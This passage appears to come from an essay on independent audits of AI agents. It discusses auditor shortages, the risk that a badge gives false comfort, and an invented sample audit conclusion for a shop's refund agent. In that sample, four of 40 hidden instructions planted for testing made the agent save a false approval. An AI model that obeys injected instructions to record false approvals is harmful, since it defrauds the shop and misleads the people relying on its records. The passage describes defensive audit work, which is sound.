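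There may also be too few people qualified to do such audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026) reports that technical AI testing is in short supply and that buyers have no clear definition of a qualified testing firm. Singapore planned to start accrediting such firms by the third quarter of 2026. Governments are also trying to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes the EU and nine countries, issued a best-practice document in July.

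The shortage of auditors should be less severe for agents than for frontier models. Much of the refund agent's audit is reading permissions, testing payment code and checking logs, which thousands of security testers can already do. They would need help writing adapted attacks and interpreting results that vary between runs. But if a law suddenly required audits of every agent, inexperienced firms would probably meet the demand with quick, superficial work. Brundage and colleagues also warn against setting thresholds that create more demand than auditors can meet.

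### False comfort

The most worrying objection is that people will trust a certificate more than they should. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that hires a red team whose tools don't match the bank's real security priorities. The team may miss important weaknesses and leave the bank with a false sense of security. Similarly, the public tends to think that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

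A narrow, dated conclusion would reduce the risk. For the refund agent, it might read like this (the results are invented):

> Between 2 and 20 November, we tested the refund agent in the configuration listed in Annex B. The payment code refused all 1,200 requests that exceeded its limits. Four of our 40 hidden instructions made the agent save a false approval. Each of the other 36 failed in all 299 runs. We examined the language model only by sending it text. These findings expire on 20 May, or earlier if the shop changes the model, a tool, a permission or a refund limit.

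Customers who read the full conclusion learn that the agent has a weakness and that the payment code limits the damage, but an "independently audited" badge shows neither. Few customers will look for the full conclusion, so the audit contract should let the shop use a badge only if it shows the expiry date and links to that conclusion.
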